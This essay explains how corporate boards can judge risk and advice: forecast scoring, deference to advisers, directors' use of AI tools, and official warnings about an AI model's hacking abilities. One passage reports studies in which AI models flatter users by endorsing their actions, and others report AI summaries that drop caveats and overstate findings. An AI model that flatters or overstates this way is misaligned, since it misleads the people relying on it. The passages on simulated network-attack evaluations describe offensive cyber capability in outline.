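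The same analysts were overconfident on one task and underconfident on another, even though both tasks were about city populations. A board that scores well when judging statements could still give ranges for AI losses that are far too narrow. It should find out whether it is overconfident or underconfident before it pays for a course that teaches caution.

One exercise from the course would be easy to use in a meeting. Suppose a director claims to be 90% sure that an agent can't pay an invoice without sign-off. The chair offers an imaginary choice between a bet that pays $1,000 if the statement is true and a spin of a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times out of ten. If the director prefers the wheel, 90% was too high. The chair then lowers the wheel's odds until the director has no preference, and that figure is the director's real confidence.

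### How a board could keep score

A board can begin with factual questions, because it can score the answers the same day. An internal auditor could write 40 statements about the company's AI systems, half of them false, and ask each director for the chance that each is true. Friedman found the same kind of overconfidence about facts as about the future. Running the survey, processing the answers and returning individual results took roughly twenty minutes per group.

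Forecasts take longer, and each needs a deadline and a named source that will settle it. Without those, a board could end up like the Canadian unit, with a fifth of its forecasts too vague to judge. Suitable questions might include:

| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Will the payments agent make a payment without sign-off before 31 March? | The payment log, checked by internal audit |
| Will the vendor report a security incident involving our data by 30 June? | The vendor's notices to the company |
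| Will staff overrule the claims model in more than 5% of cases next quarter? | The claims system's records |
| Will the vendor withdraw the model we rely on before the end of the year? | The vendor's public announcements |

Directors and advisers should write down their probabilities privately, before anyone speaks. They should all answer the same questions on the same day, since a forecast made a week before the deadline is usually easier than one made six months before. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of two seasons of a forecasting tournament, found that allowing for timing gave a better measure of skill. The board should also score a simple baseline, such as last year's rate of incidents, because an adviser who can't beat it is adding little on those questions.

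Averaging the directors' forecasts gives a small but certain benefit. If one director says 90% and another says 50%, their average is 70%. If the event happens, the two directors score 0.01 and 0.25, which averages 0.13, while the 70% forecast scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the directors' scores average 0.53, while the 70% forecast scores 0.49. The average forecast's score is 0.04 better either way, and this benefit grows as the directors' forecasts move further apart.

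Prizes give advisers a reason to report probabilities they don't believe. If the board promises next year's contract to the adviser with the best score, one who is slightly behind may do better to report 100% instead of an honest 60% and hope to get lucky. The adviser in the lead has a reason to play safe, as MacKay admits to having done while ahead in a football forecasting tournament. A bonus for passing a threshold causes a similar problem, and MacKay shows that to avoid it, any reward has to rise in proportion to the score.

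Managers can also influence the events they forecast. A manager who forecasts a 5% chance of unauthorised payments may tighten controls to make the forecast look accurate. The score then becomes a worse measure of judgment, although boards would welcome the tighter controls.

Directors could answer the same forecasting questions before and after a briefing. If their scores improve, the briefing helped. If their forecasts become more extreme and their scores get worse, the briefing made them more confident without making them better informed.

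### How many forecasts a score needs

Ten judgments can be enough to reveal severe overconfidence. Someone whose 90% judgments are well calibrated would get six or fewer out of ten right only about 1% of the time, so a director who scores that low has almost certainly been too sure. Milder overconfidence takes more judgments to detect. If only 80% of a director's 90% judgments are true, the most likely score is eight out of ten, and a calibrated person would score that low or lower 26% of the time. With 50 judgments, the chance that a calibrated person would get 40 or fewer right is about 2%.

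Comparing two advisers takes more questions. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 100-question tournaments in which he knew the true probabilities. A forecaster who was typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was typically off by 15 in about three out of four tournaments. When their typical errors differed by 10 points, the better forecaster won about nine times in ten.

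Picking the best forecaster from a crowd is much less reliable. In one simulation of a contest with 300 forecasters, some of them almost perfect, the winner was most often someone ranked near 100th in true ability. The best forecasters gave nearly identical answers, so their scores were nearly identical, and a few of the many weaker ones got lucky and beat them. The effect was smaller when nobody was close to perfect. First place in a large forecasting contest is therefore weaker evidence of a consultant's skill than it seems, and the board should ask for results from several contests.

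*Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, from the forecasting site Metaculus, tested a perfect forecaster against one who was off by 6.5 points on average. With 50 questions, the worse forecaster came out ahead about 24% of the time. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time.

All of these simulations treat the questions as independent, but the answers to a board's questions about AI often depend on the same thing, such as whether a vendor's next model works well. If the differences between two advisers' scores have an average correlation of 0.05 between pairs of questions, 100 questions provide only as much information as about 17 independent ones. Ten directors answering ten questions don't provide 100 independent tests either, because one surprise can make all ten wrong.

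Advisers' accuracy is even harder to compare on rare events. If the true chance of some failure is 1%, and one adviser always says 1% while another always says 3%, it would take about 400 independent questions for the expected gap between their Brier scores to reach twice its standard error. Few boards could gather that many, even about serious data leaks.

A board that asks five questions at each of four meetings a year would need five years to reach 100 questions. By then the AI systems, and probably some of the advisers, would have changed. At 25 questions a quarter, the board would reach 100 in a year. In the first year, the directors would learn a good deal about their own overconfidence, but usually not enough to decide which of two competent advisers to trust.

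*The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, also puts the number needed to separate skill from luck at around 100, and describes a shortcut. Instead of waiting for outcomes, the board can compare each adviser's forecasts with a large group's average forecast, which is usually fairly accurate. But this rewards agreement with the group even when the whole group is wrong. In August 2025, anyone who foresaw how fast AI would improve on FrontierMath would have scored worse for it.

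## When leaders defer to an adviser or to an AI summary

Comparing two competent advisers takes around 100 settled forecasts, so directors usually have to decide whom to trust long before they have a useful score. Trusting an expert is often sensible, because a director who knows little about AI and works out a model's safety alone will probably do worse than one who accepts a good evaluator's figure. Delaware law also lets directors rely in good faith on reports. Reliance is justified if the director has some reason, beyond a job title or a confident manner, to think that this particular adviser is right; otherwise it is deference.

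### Signs of a reliable adviser

A director who can't follow the technical evidence can still look for four signs, though each can mislead:

| Sign | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A good record | Skill usually carries over to similar questions | A few successes may be luck, and skill at predicting data breaches may not extend to AI agents |
| Clear reasons | Explaining an estimate exposes untested assumptions | A fluent speaker can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer |
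| No stake in the decision | An adviser who gains from a "yes" has a motive to shade the estimate | An adviser with a stake may be right, and one without may be careless |
| Agreement with other experts | Experts who work separately seldom make the same mistake | Experts who all read one vendor's report can repeat its error |

Suppose a director thinks an agent's payment controls are equally likely to work or fail. Three experts, each right 80% of the time, all say the controls work. If each ran a separate test, the odds that the controls work are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. If all three relied on the same vendor test, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. The director can find out which figure is closer by asking each expert what they examined.

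People also tend to trust advisers who agree with them. *Psychology of advisor choice* describes an experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) in which some participants never learned whether their answers were right. Advisers who often agreed with these participants influenced them more than equally accurate advisers who agreed less often. Directors get no feedback on the most serious AI risks, so they could easily mistake an adviser who shares their views for an accurate one.

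### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists study advice with the judge-adviser experiment. A person (the judge) estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the fraction of the gap between the two estimates that the judge closes:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

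Suppose a director puts the chance of an unauthorised payment this year at 10%, a security adviser says 30%, and the director moves to 18%. The director has moved 8 of the 20 percentage points towards the adviser's estimate, so the weight on the advice is 8/20, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the director ignored the advice, and 1 means the director adopted it completely. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues describe the final answer as a weighted average of the two estimates, which here is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30%.

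Across more than a hundred samples, the average weight people put on advice is about 0.39, which is usually too low. If the adviser knows as much as the judge, a weight of 0.5 gives better answers on average, because their errors partly cancel out. People give more weight to advisers whom the experimenter describes as good (0.48), but they treat those described as poor (0.32) much like those described neutrally (0.37).

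How much weight a director should give an adviser's estimate depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose the director is typically off by 12 percentage points and the adviser by 4, and their errors are unrelated. The advice should then get a weight of 12² / (12² + 4²) = 0.9. If the adviser also wants the project approved and shifts every estimate by 10 points, the adviser's average squared error rises from 16 to 116, and the best weight falls to 144/260, or 0.55. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* makes a similar case for discounting advice, on the grounds that people bring habits from ordinary life, where trusting too easily can do them great harm.

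An average weight of 0.39 could mean that everybody moves 39% of the way to the adviser's estimate, or that 39 people in 100 copy the adviser and the other 61 ignore the advice. Most participants in these experiments got their advice from a stranger through a computer. A director who rejects the chief executive's estimate does so in front of colleagues and then has to keep working with the chief executive, so boards may defer more than the participants did. On the other hand, pairs of people who make estimates together give advice less weight than individuals do, because they are more confident.

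### When people take too much advice

People give advice too much weight on hard questions and too little on easy ones, according to the investment research site CXO Advisory's summary of several experiments. The advisers were other participants, who generally knew no more than the people they advised. Hard questions made people less confident in themselves and more confident in their advisers, even though the advisers faced the same questions.

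An engineer probably knows much more than a director about whether a filter catches forged invoices, so the director should give the engineer's estimate a lot of weight. The director may make the mistake of deferring just as readily on whether AI will escape human control by 2040, although neither of them has much evidence about that.

In the same experiments, people were at least as attentive to advice they had asked for as to unsolicited advice. Other researchers have found that people give more weight to advice they paid for than to equally good free advice. A board that commissions a consultant's report on a subject it finds difficult is therefore likely to give the report too much weight, for reasons unrelated to its quality.

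Confident advisers also get more weight than they deserve. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) review research showing that people often assume a more confident person knows more. When people can't easily check accuracy, they tend to prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones. Some advisers seem to know this and exaggerate their certainty.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs an adviser trust

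Advisers who exaggerate in this way may be misjudging their audience. In an earlier paper, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 people, many of whom were predicting sports results. In examples from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), participants marked down an adviser who began "I am not sure, but I think" a team would win, but not one who gave the team a 57% chance or a range for the score. Given a direct choice, most people picked the adviser whose advice included the uncertainty. The one exception was "probably", which people disliked even from an adviser who otherwise sounded confident.

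The 2023 paper tested whether people also act on such advice. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants made a forecast, saw an adviser's best guess and, in most of the studies, chose which of the two would determine their bonus. Some saw only the best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

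Most of these participants were American sports fans recruited online, and the ranges came from real data. A risk officer's range for an AI disaster would rest mostly on judgment, and directors might trust it less. Still, the results give little support to managers who leave out ranges because they think boards want certainty. An officer will probably keep the board's trust by saying "our best estimate is 5%, and it could be anywhere from 1% to 15%", but may lose it by starting with "I'm no expert, but".

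The range made good and poor advice more persuasive to a similar degree, so a board shouldn't take a range as a sign that the adviser is well calibrated.

### Legislators who followed a colleague

Directors often take their view from a better-informed colleague rather than the adviser. Legislators do too, and the political scientist Adam Zelizer measured how often in two experiments (*Legislating while Learning*, 2018). He worked as an unpaid intern for a group of state legislators interested in veterans' affairs. In 2015 and 2016, he or another staff member briefed legislators on randomly chosen bills, using a one-page report and a short conversation.

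Most legislators shared an office suite with one or two others, so Zelizer could check whether briefing one legislator changed what an officemate did. He measured cosponsorship, in which a legislator publicly signs on to a bill. When no one in the office was briefed, legislators cosponsored about 10% of the bills.

| Who received the briefing | Rise in the chance of cosponsoring the bill |
|---|---|
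| The legislator only | 4.5 percentage points |
| The officemate only | 3.5 points |
| Both | 11.8 points |

For every ten legislators whom a briefing won over, about eight officemates followed. This ratio is rough because the estimates for both groups have wide margins of error, and in a later interview Zelizer put it at six for every ten. According to *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (2019), the officemates who followed mostly did so some weeks after the briefed legislators, as if they had copied their colleagues' positions. But Zelizer couldn't observe whether they had copied or had talked the bill over first.

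Legislators may have paid attention to who briefed them. In the second experiment, an interest-group advocate gave some of the briefings. Zelizer's supplementary materials for *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2018) report estimated effects of 0.7 points for the advocate and 4.4 points for the staff member, after adjusting for differences between bills and legislators, but the margins of error are too wide to show that the two effects differed.

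Legislators chose their own officemates, who were usually friends and always from the same party, so they may have been following friends regardless of how well informed those friends were. Research by Christian Fong, whom Grossmann (2022) interviews in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, helps separate the effect of expertise from that of friendship. Fong studied members of Congress who joined a committee mid-session and so began to learn about its subject. The colleagues who usually backed their bills then voted with them about four more times per session on that subject. The relationships already existed and only the expertise was new, so people seem to follow knowledge as well as friends.

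The experiments show that a briefing can influence people who never heard it, but neither researcher measured whether those people made better decisions as a result. Zelizer's bills were popular and uncontroversial, and he expected the briefings to raise support for them.

### A board with one technical director

Many boards have at most one member who understands AI. *AI oversight is growing faster than board expertise in Canada* (Kervin, 2026) reports that 6% of directors at 60 of Canada's largest listed companies met researchers' criteria for AI literacy, equivalent to less than one director on a board of twelve.

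If the other directors follow the one with technical expertise, a unanimous vote may reflect only one person's opinion. Whether this is a problem depends on how good that opinion is. Suppose nine non-technical directors would each be right 60% of the time about whether an AI project is safe enough, and they judge independently. A majority of them would be right 73% of the time. If the technical director is right 80% of the time, they would do better to follow. If that director's knowledge is out of date and the figure is only 60%, following lowers the board's accuracy from 73% to 60%. In practice, the nine would have read the same board paper and would share some of its errors, so their majority would be right less than 73% of the time.

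The board should therefore find out what the technical director knows that the others don't. A director who questioned the engineers and asked which systems the testers could not attack has added evidence. If the director only read management's paper, their view adds no evidence, and colleagues may count management's view twice after hearing it from both. In Zelizer's experiments, being briefed and having a briefed officemate had a larger combined effect (11.8 points) than the sum of their separate effects (8.0 points). A trusted colleague's support is some evidence, because it shows that someone with similar aims heard the case and accepted it, but it is much weaker evidence than a second test.

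It would also help if the technical director spoke last, after everyone else had written down an estimate. The others could still change their minds, and the chair would know how many did.

### How directors use AI tools

Directors can now also ask an AI tool. *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) reports a survey of 104 directors of US public companies. Of these, 82% had used generative AI for board work in the past six months, up from 66% in September 2025. About 45% had used it to prepare for discussions or compare their company with others, and about 30% to summarise board papers. Diligent, which sells software to boards, was a partner in the survey. PwC's figure is much lower, at 40%, but it covers oversight work.

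*AI: Growth in Directors' Use Outpacing Governance* (Morrison, 2026) lists learning about unfamiliar technical topics among directors' most common uses of AI. Risk committee members did this more than other directors (68% vs. 44%), so the directors most responsible for judging risk may also be the ones who learn most from AI.

Companies know little about how their directors use AI. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed company secretaries, lawyers and other governance staff. Of those at public companies, 71% did not know whether their directors had used AI for meetings, and 51% said their company had no AI policy for the board. Only 8% said their company expected a person to check AI output or its sources.

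Directors on the same board may well use the same AI tool. In a survey by OnBoard (2026), another seller of board software, 58% of respondents used ChatGPT for board work and 53% used Microsoft Copilot. If five directors raise the same worry because they gave the same paper to the same model, the chair may think that five people noticed it independently.

### Summaries that lose the caveats

A one-page summary of a 200-page board pack must leave out nearly everything, and caveats are easy to cut because the main finding reads well without them. In the invented example of the stolen password, a summary could accurately report "vendor rates risk low" but omit the evaluator's caveats.

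Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts. Most of the ten models tended to state findings more broadly than the original texts did, even when told to be accurate. Three models did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of an overly broad claim were almost five times as high in AI summaries as in human-written ones.

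AI models have improved a lot since then, and a scientific article differs from a board paper, so a director can't infer from these rates how often today's tools make the mistake. To find out, the company secretary could take ten old board papers, list the caveats that turned out to matter, have the directors' usual tool summarise each paper, and count how many of those caveats appear in the summaries.

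Some caveats may be lost before board materials reach a director. Comments in Deloitte's survey suggest that managers and governance staff also use AI to prepare those materials. If an AI-written paper keeps 70% of the engineers' caveats and an AI summary of the paper keeps 70% of those, a director who reads only the summary sees about half of the original caveats.

### AI that agrees or persuades

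An AI tool can also mislead by agreeing with its user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, people rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more. The questions concerned personal matters such as quarrels, and newer models may behave differently. But a director who asks "Isn't this vendor's safety testing quite thorough?" invites the same kind of answer and is unlikely to notice a problem with it.

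AI advice can also make executives more certain without making them more accurate. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, showed nearly 300 executives and managers the recent share price of the chipmaker Nvidia and asked them to predict it a month ahead. Half then asked ChatGPT questions and half talked to their peers, after which everyone could revise their forecasts. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while the peer group became more cautious and its forecasts improved. The researchers think ChatGPT's detailed, authoritative answers contributed to the overconfidence.

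The forecasts all concerned one share, so the cautious group may have done better partly because of how that share happened to move. The optimism does fit the finding in *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) that language models of that time gave too much weight to recent returns, as people do. Today's best AI systems forecast almost as well as professionals, and a similar experiment with one of them might give better results, but its users might still become too sure. This is some of the most relevant evidence available because the participants were real executives, although they were judging a share price rather than a danger.

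### The case for AI as an independent source

Jørgensen argues that AI makes directors less dependent on management by giving them analysis that only managers used to have. Jørgensen works for a company that sells board software, but the argument is serious. In Deloitte's survey, 77% of public companies had used management briefings to improve the board's understanding of AI, and only 26% had brought in outside experts. An AI tool gives directors an outside source they can consult at any time.

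Some chairs already use AI in this way. INSEAD Knowledge's *How forward thinking boards are using AI* describes a Swiss chair who runs board papers through ChatGPT to produce questions for the meeting. An Austrian chair asked a language model to simulate scenarios for a proposed acquisition, and the board decided the deal was too risky. Managers there have routinely included scenarios in their proposals since then. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) also reports that boards use AI to rehearse meetings and challenge management. Nobody can say whether the Austrian board was right to reject the deal, and INSEAD chose its examples to show what is possible. But better proposals from management are a gain even if that decision was wrong.

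AI could help most with the fear of looking like a novice, which kept directors in the British interviews from asking basic questions about cybersecurity. A director can privately ask an AI tool what "prompt injection" means, then ask the security chief whether the company has tested for it.

AI can't find facts that management left out of the board papers and nobody published. With such a tool, Blue Bell's directors could have learned that an ice cream maker should test for listeria and that their papers contained no results, but not that the tests were coming back positive. Directors gain more independence by using AI to work out what is missing from a paper than by using it to summarize the paper.

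### Three ways to reduce deference

The simplest remedy is for directors to write down an estimate before they hear the adviser or open the summary. They can then see how far their estimate moved and ask why. But people who do this in judge-adviser experiments still give the advice too little weight on average. A director who has guessed 10% may stick to it when an expert with good evidence says 30%. Directors should keep the first estimate private so that they don't have to defend it in front of colleagues.

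A second adviser helps if that person works from separate evidence and hasn't seen the first one's answer. A second AI tool that reads the same paper adds no separate evidence, though it may catch a caveat that the first tool left out. Colleagues cost less, and talking to peers improved the forecasts in the Nvidia experiment, but they help less when they have all sat through the same briefing. A second opinion can also be a waste of money. If the first adviser puts the chance of a breach at 5% and the board would approve the project at anything below 20%, the board needs a second opinion only if it thinks the first could be badly wrong.

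Directors can also ask what would change the adviser's mind. If a security chief answers, "I'd raise my estimate from 5% to 30% if an outside team got past the payment filter," the board can commission that test. An adviser who can't think of anything may be defending a position. An adviser can also dodge the question by naming something that will never happen, so directors should ask how likely the finding is and when the company could have it.

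The question works less well on an AI tool, which can list sensible conditions whether or not its estimate depended on them. A better check is to ask the tool how likely a statement is to be true and, in a separate conversation, how likely its opposite is, as Friedman did with separate groups of officials. If the tool gives the filter a 90% chance of catching a forged invoice and a 30% chance of missing one, at least one answer is wrong.

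## When a briefing causes alarm

Directors who defer to an adviser take on the adviser's mistakes, but a briefing can alarm them even when every fact in it is true. In April 2026, two of the most senior US officials warned the heads of the country's largest banks about an AI model. Outsiders can partly reconstruct the evidence behind the warning, but nobody has published what the bankers believed before or after it, so we can't tell whether it alarmed them.

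### Why a detailed story seems likelier

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because of a basic rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Two events together can't be more likely than either one alone, because adding an event multiplies the probability by at most 1. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's payments agent leaks customer data next year. If it does, there is a 40% chance that a forged invoice tricked it, and in that case a 50% chance that the thief posts the data online. The full story has a probability of 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 2%, which is only a fifth of the total risk of a leak. Yet a board that hears the full story may consider a leak more likely than a board told only that "the agent could leak data".

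Professional forecasters make this mistake too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested some at a 1982 conference and published the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations that year. The typical answer was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the break with an invasion. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break that the first group would have had to think of for themselves.

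A new reason to expect a leak can be real information, so a director who had never thought of forged invoices should raise their estimate of a leak after hearing about them. But they would be wrong to rate a leak through forged invoices as more likely than a leak from any cause. A chair can prevent this error by asking first for the overall chance of a leak, and then for the share of it that forged invoices account for.

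A board can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing each story as far-fetched without considering how many there are. If an attacker has 50 independent routes into a company and each has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

### Dread and attention

Dread makes people less sensitive to probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a painful electric shock. These were the median answers:

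| What they wanted to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| The shock | $7 | $10 |

The probability of the shock rose 99-fold, but the amount participants would pay to avoid it rose by less than half. If directors react the same way to the risk of an AI-assisted massacre, they might spend about as much to eliminate a 0.1% chance of one as a 5% chance. However, the payments were hypothetical, and the participants were not directors, who would discuss the decision first and spend a company's money.

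Vivid language on its own may matter less than people assume. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the research in 1982 and found little evidence that vivid information persuades people more than dull information.

Storytelling also had no clear advantage in the largest field experiment on how lawmakers respond to messages about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI policy laboratory at Purdue University, worked with a think tank to email every US state legislator, about 7,300 people. They sent each legislator one of six messages at random. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, or the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control message gave only basic information about the think tank. Stories raised engagement by about 30% over the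 control, and expert information raised it by about as much.

The study counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar. Schiff and Schiff call the messages persuasive, but clicks measure attention, and nobody tested whether the legislators' beliefs became more accurate. The 30% increase is relative, so if 10 in 100 legislators would have responded to the control message, 13 would have responded to a story.

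The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT appeared, when AI was new to most legislatures. Legislatures in states that had not yet passed AI laws responded more, so the messages may have worked best on people new to the subject, and few directors are new to AI stories now. Still, the study doesn't support a risk officer who thinks a board will ignore anything but a horror story, since a fact sheet drew about as much attention.

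### The Mythos meeting

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company said it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected companies access through an effort called Project Glasswing so they could repair important software first.

The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury at short notice. Many were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. His bank was a named partner in Project Glasswing, so it was unusually well placed to test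 Anthropic's claims itself.

The public knows very little about what Bessent and Powell said. The clearest on-the-record account comes from Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, who told Fox News that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks to make sure that they were aware of them" (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). Anonymous sources added that the officials wanted the banks to take precautions. None of these accounts includes a probability, a date or a description of the attack the officials feared.

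The meeting also produced no written record, according to one commentator, a master's student at Cornell Law School, in Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. The bankers may have kept their own notes. The article also says that the Treasury declined to respond to press inquiries, but CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* quotes a Treasury spokesman. The spokesman described a government taskforce and plans for further meetings but did not say what the bankers had heard.

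A bank chief who returned with no document had to brief colleagues from memory. "This model can break into weakly defended networks" could easily become "this model can break into banks", and nobody could check which the officials had said. The Notice & Comment article proposes that agencies send everyone at such a meeting a confidential written summary, which they would have to pass to their board's risk committee. A summary would also help a court decide whether the warning was a red flag that the board had a duty to act on. But officials have reasons not to write one, because lawyers can demand written records and a document limits what an agency can do later.

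Other regulators put their warnings in writing. *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 29 April the regulator emailed technology, security and risk chiefs at banks and insurers, telling them that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". Reuters later obtained a partly redacted copy of the email. *Nya hotet mot bankerna stavas AI och inte kredit* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank wrote to the heads of about 110 banks on 7 July and asked for action plans by 31 October. A board can check its bank's plan against a letter like that.

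### Rank as evidence

Listeners can learn something from the rank of the people giving a warning. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the officials feared for the whole financial system and that the meeting had nothing to do with the government's separate disputes with Anthropic. The inference was reasonable because the Federal Reserve has its own bank examiners and guards its independence.

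But Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the launch, so at least part of their concern was based on the company's own tests. A banker who read Anthropic's announcement and then heard the same warning from Powell may have thought that two independent sources agreed, even though Powell's warning was partly based on what Anthropic had reported.

On 15 April, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell sent out a memo, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), based on news reports of the meeting. The memo cites the meeting's urgency as one reason for companies to pay more attention to security. It recommends faster software updates, tighter access controls and closer checks on suppliers, and says that none of these measures is new. A director who read the memo would have learned how worried the officials seemed, but not how likely an attack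 was.

SouthState's *How to explain the Claude Mythos risk to your bank board* tells bankers that risks that look manageable individually "can converge into a single business-disrupting and reportable event", and that it is "myopic" to think a bank is safe because a person monitors its AI. Both points may be right, but a board can't judge from "can converge" whether the chance is 1% or 50%.

### What later evidence showed

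Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, soon tested Mythos independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

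The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Large banks employ people to watch for intruders, so the test did not show whether Mythos could successfully attack one, which was what mattered most to the bankers at the Treasury.

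In May, a newer version of Mythos completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, luck could explain the rise from three successes to six, so the second simulation is better evidence of progress. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute had already cut its estimate of how long AI's hacking ability takes to double, from eight months to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

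Several of the largest banks, meanwhile, got access to Mythos and learned about flaws in their own systems. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) describes what they found, mostly from anonymous sources. Mythos identified between several hundred and several thousand flaws of low to moderate severity. The count sounds worse than the severity rating, but the rating could mislead too, because Mythos was good at linking minor flaws into a serious one. Banks began fixing in days flaws that they might once have left for weeks, replaced old software and shared their findings with smaller banks. Some expected to take systems offline more often as a result.

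The meeting wasn't the only reason for this work, since banks with access to Mythos could see the flaws for themselves. The repairs also don't show that the bankers had judged the danger correctly, because a bank that had overestimated the risk would have fixed the flaws too.

Some experts thought the reaction was excessive. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* reports that Yann LeCun dismissed it as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. If that is true, Mythos was less remarkable than Anthropic suggested, but banks were in more danger, because keeping one model from the public would not stop criminals from using others to do the same things. A director who heard only the word "drama" could have wrongly concluded that banks were in less danger.

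A later review by the European Central Bank found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). These were not the banks at the Treasury, and a deficiency can be minor, but the figure makes it harder to assume that banks are "well-defended".

The evidence as a whole justified raising the estimated risk from AI-assisted attacks, and it grew stronger after the meeting. Nobody collected the numbers needed to tell whether the bankers raised their estimates too much. Waiting won't settle the question either, because if no large bank suffers such an attack, the officials may have exaggerated the danger or the banks may have repaired the flaws in time.

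### Two warnings about encryption

Two announcements about encryption show how much the specifics of a warning matter. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published mathematical results on lattice cryptography, the basis of new US standards meant to withstand quantum computers. On 2 December, US security agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting encryption already in use.

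| | Published lattice results | Undisclosed discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| What they affect | Some of the mathematics behind the new standards | Some encryption now in use, which officials have not named |
| Who can check them | Any cryptographer | People with access to the restricted findings |
| Danger today | No practical threat to the standards | No "immediate and widespread threat" |
| US officials' advice | Keep moving to the new standards | Move to them faster |

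Anthropic sent the lattice results to outside cryptographers two weeks before publishing them, and a panel of 21 experts released an assessment on the day of publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the new attack needs a large quantum computer and far more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. Even against the weakest versions of the standards, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with 302 digits.

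Besides reassuring people, the panel said that it expected researchers to improve the attack soon and that nobody yet knew whether those improvements would threaten the standards. It recommended developing alternatives based on different mathematics, and reported that some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for a related family of systems. A director could learn from two pages what was safe, what was in doubt, and what to do in the meantime.

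Officials largely agreed. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its new standards but that organisations should "aggressively accelerate" the switch to them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to keep to its existing timetable, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026).

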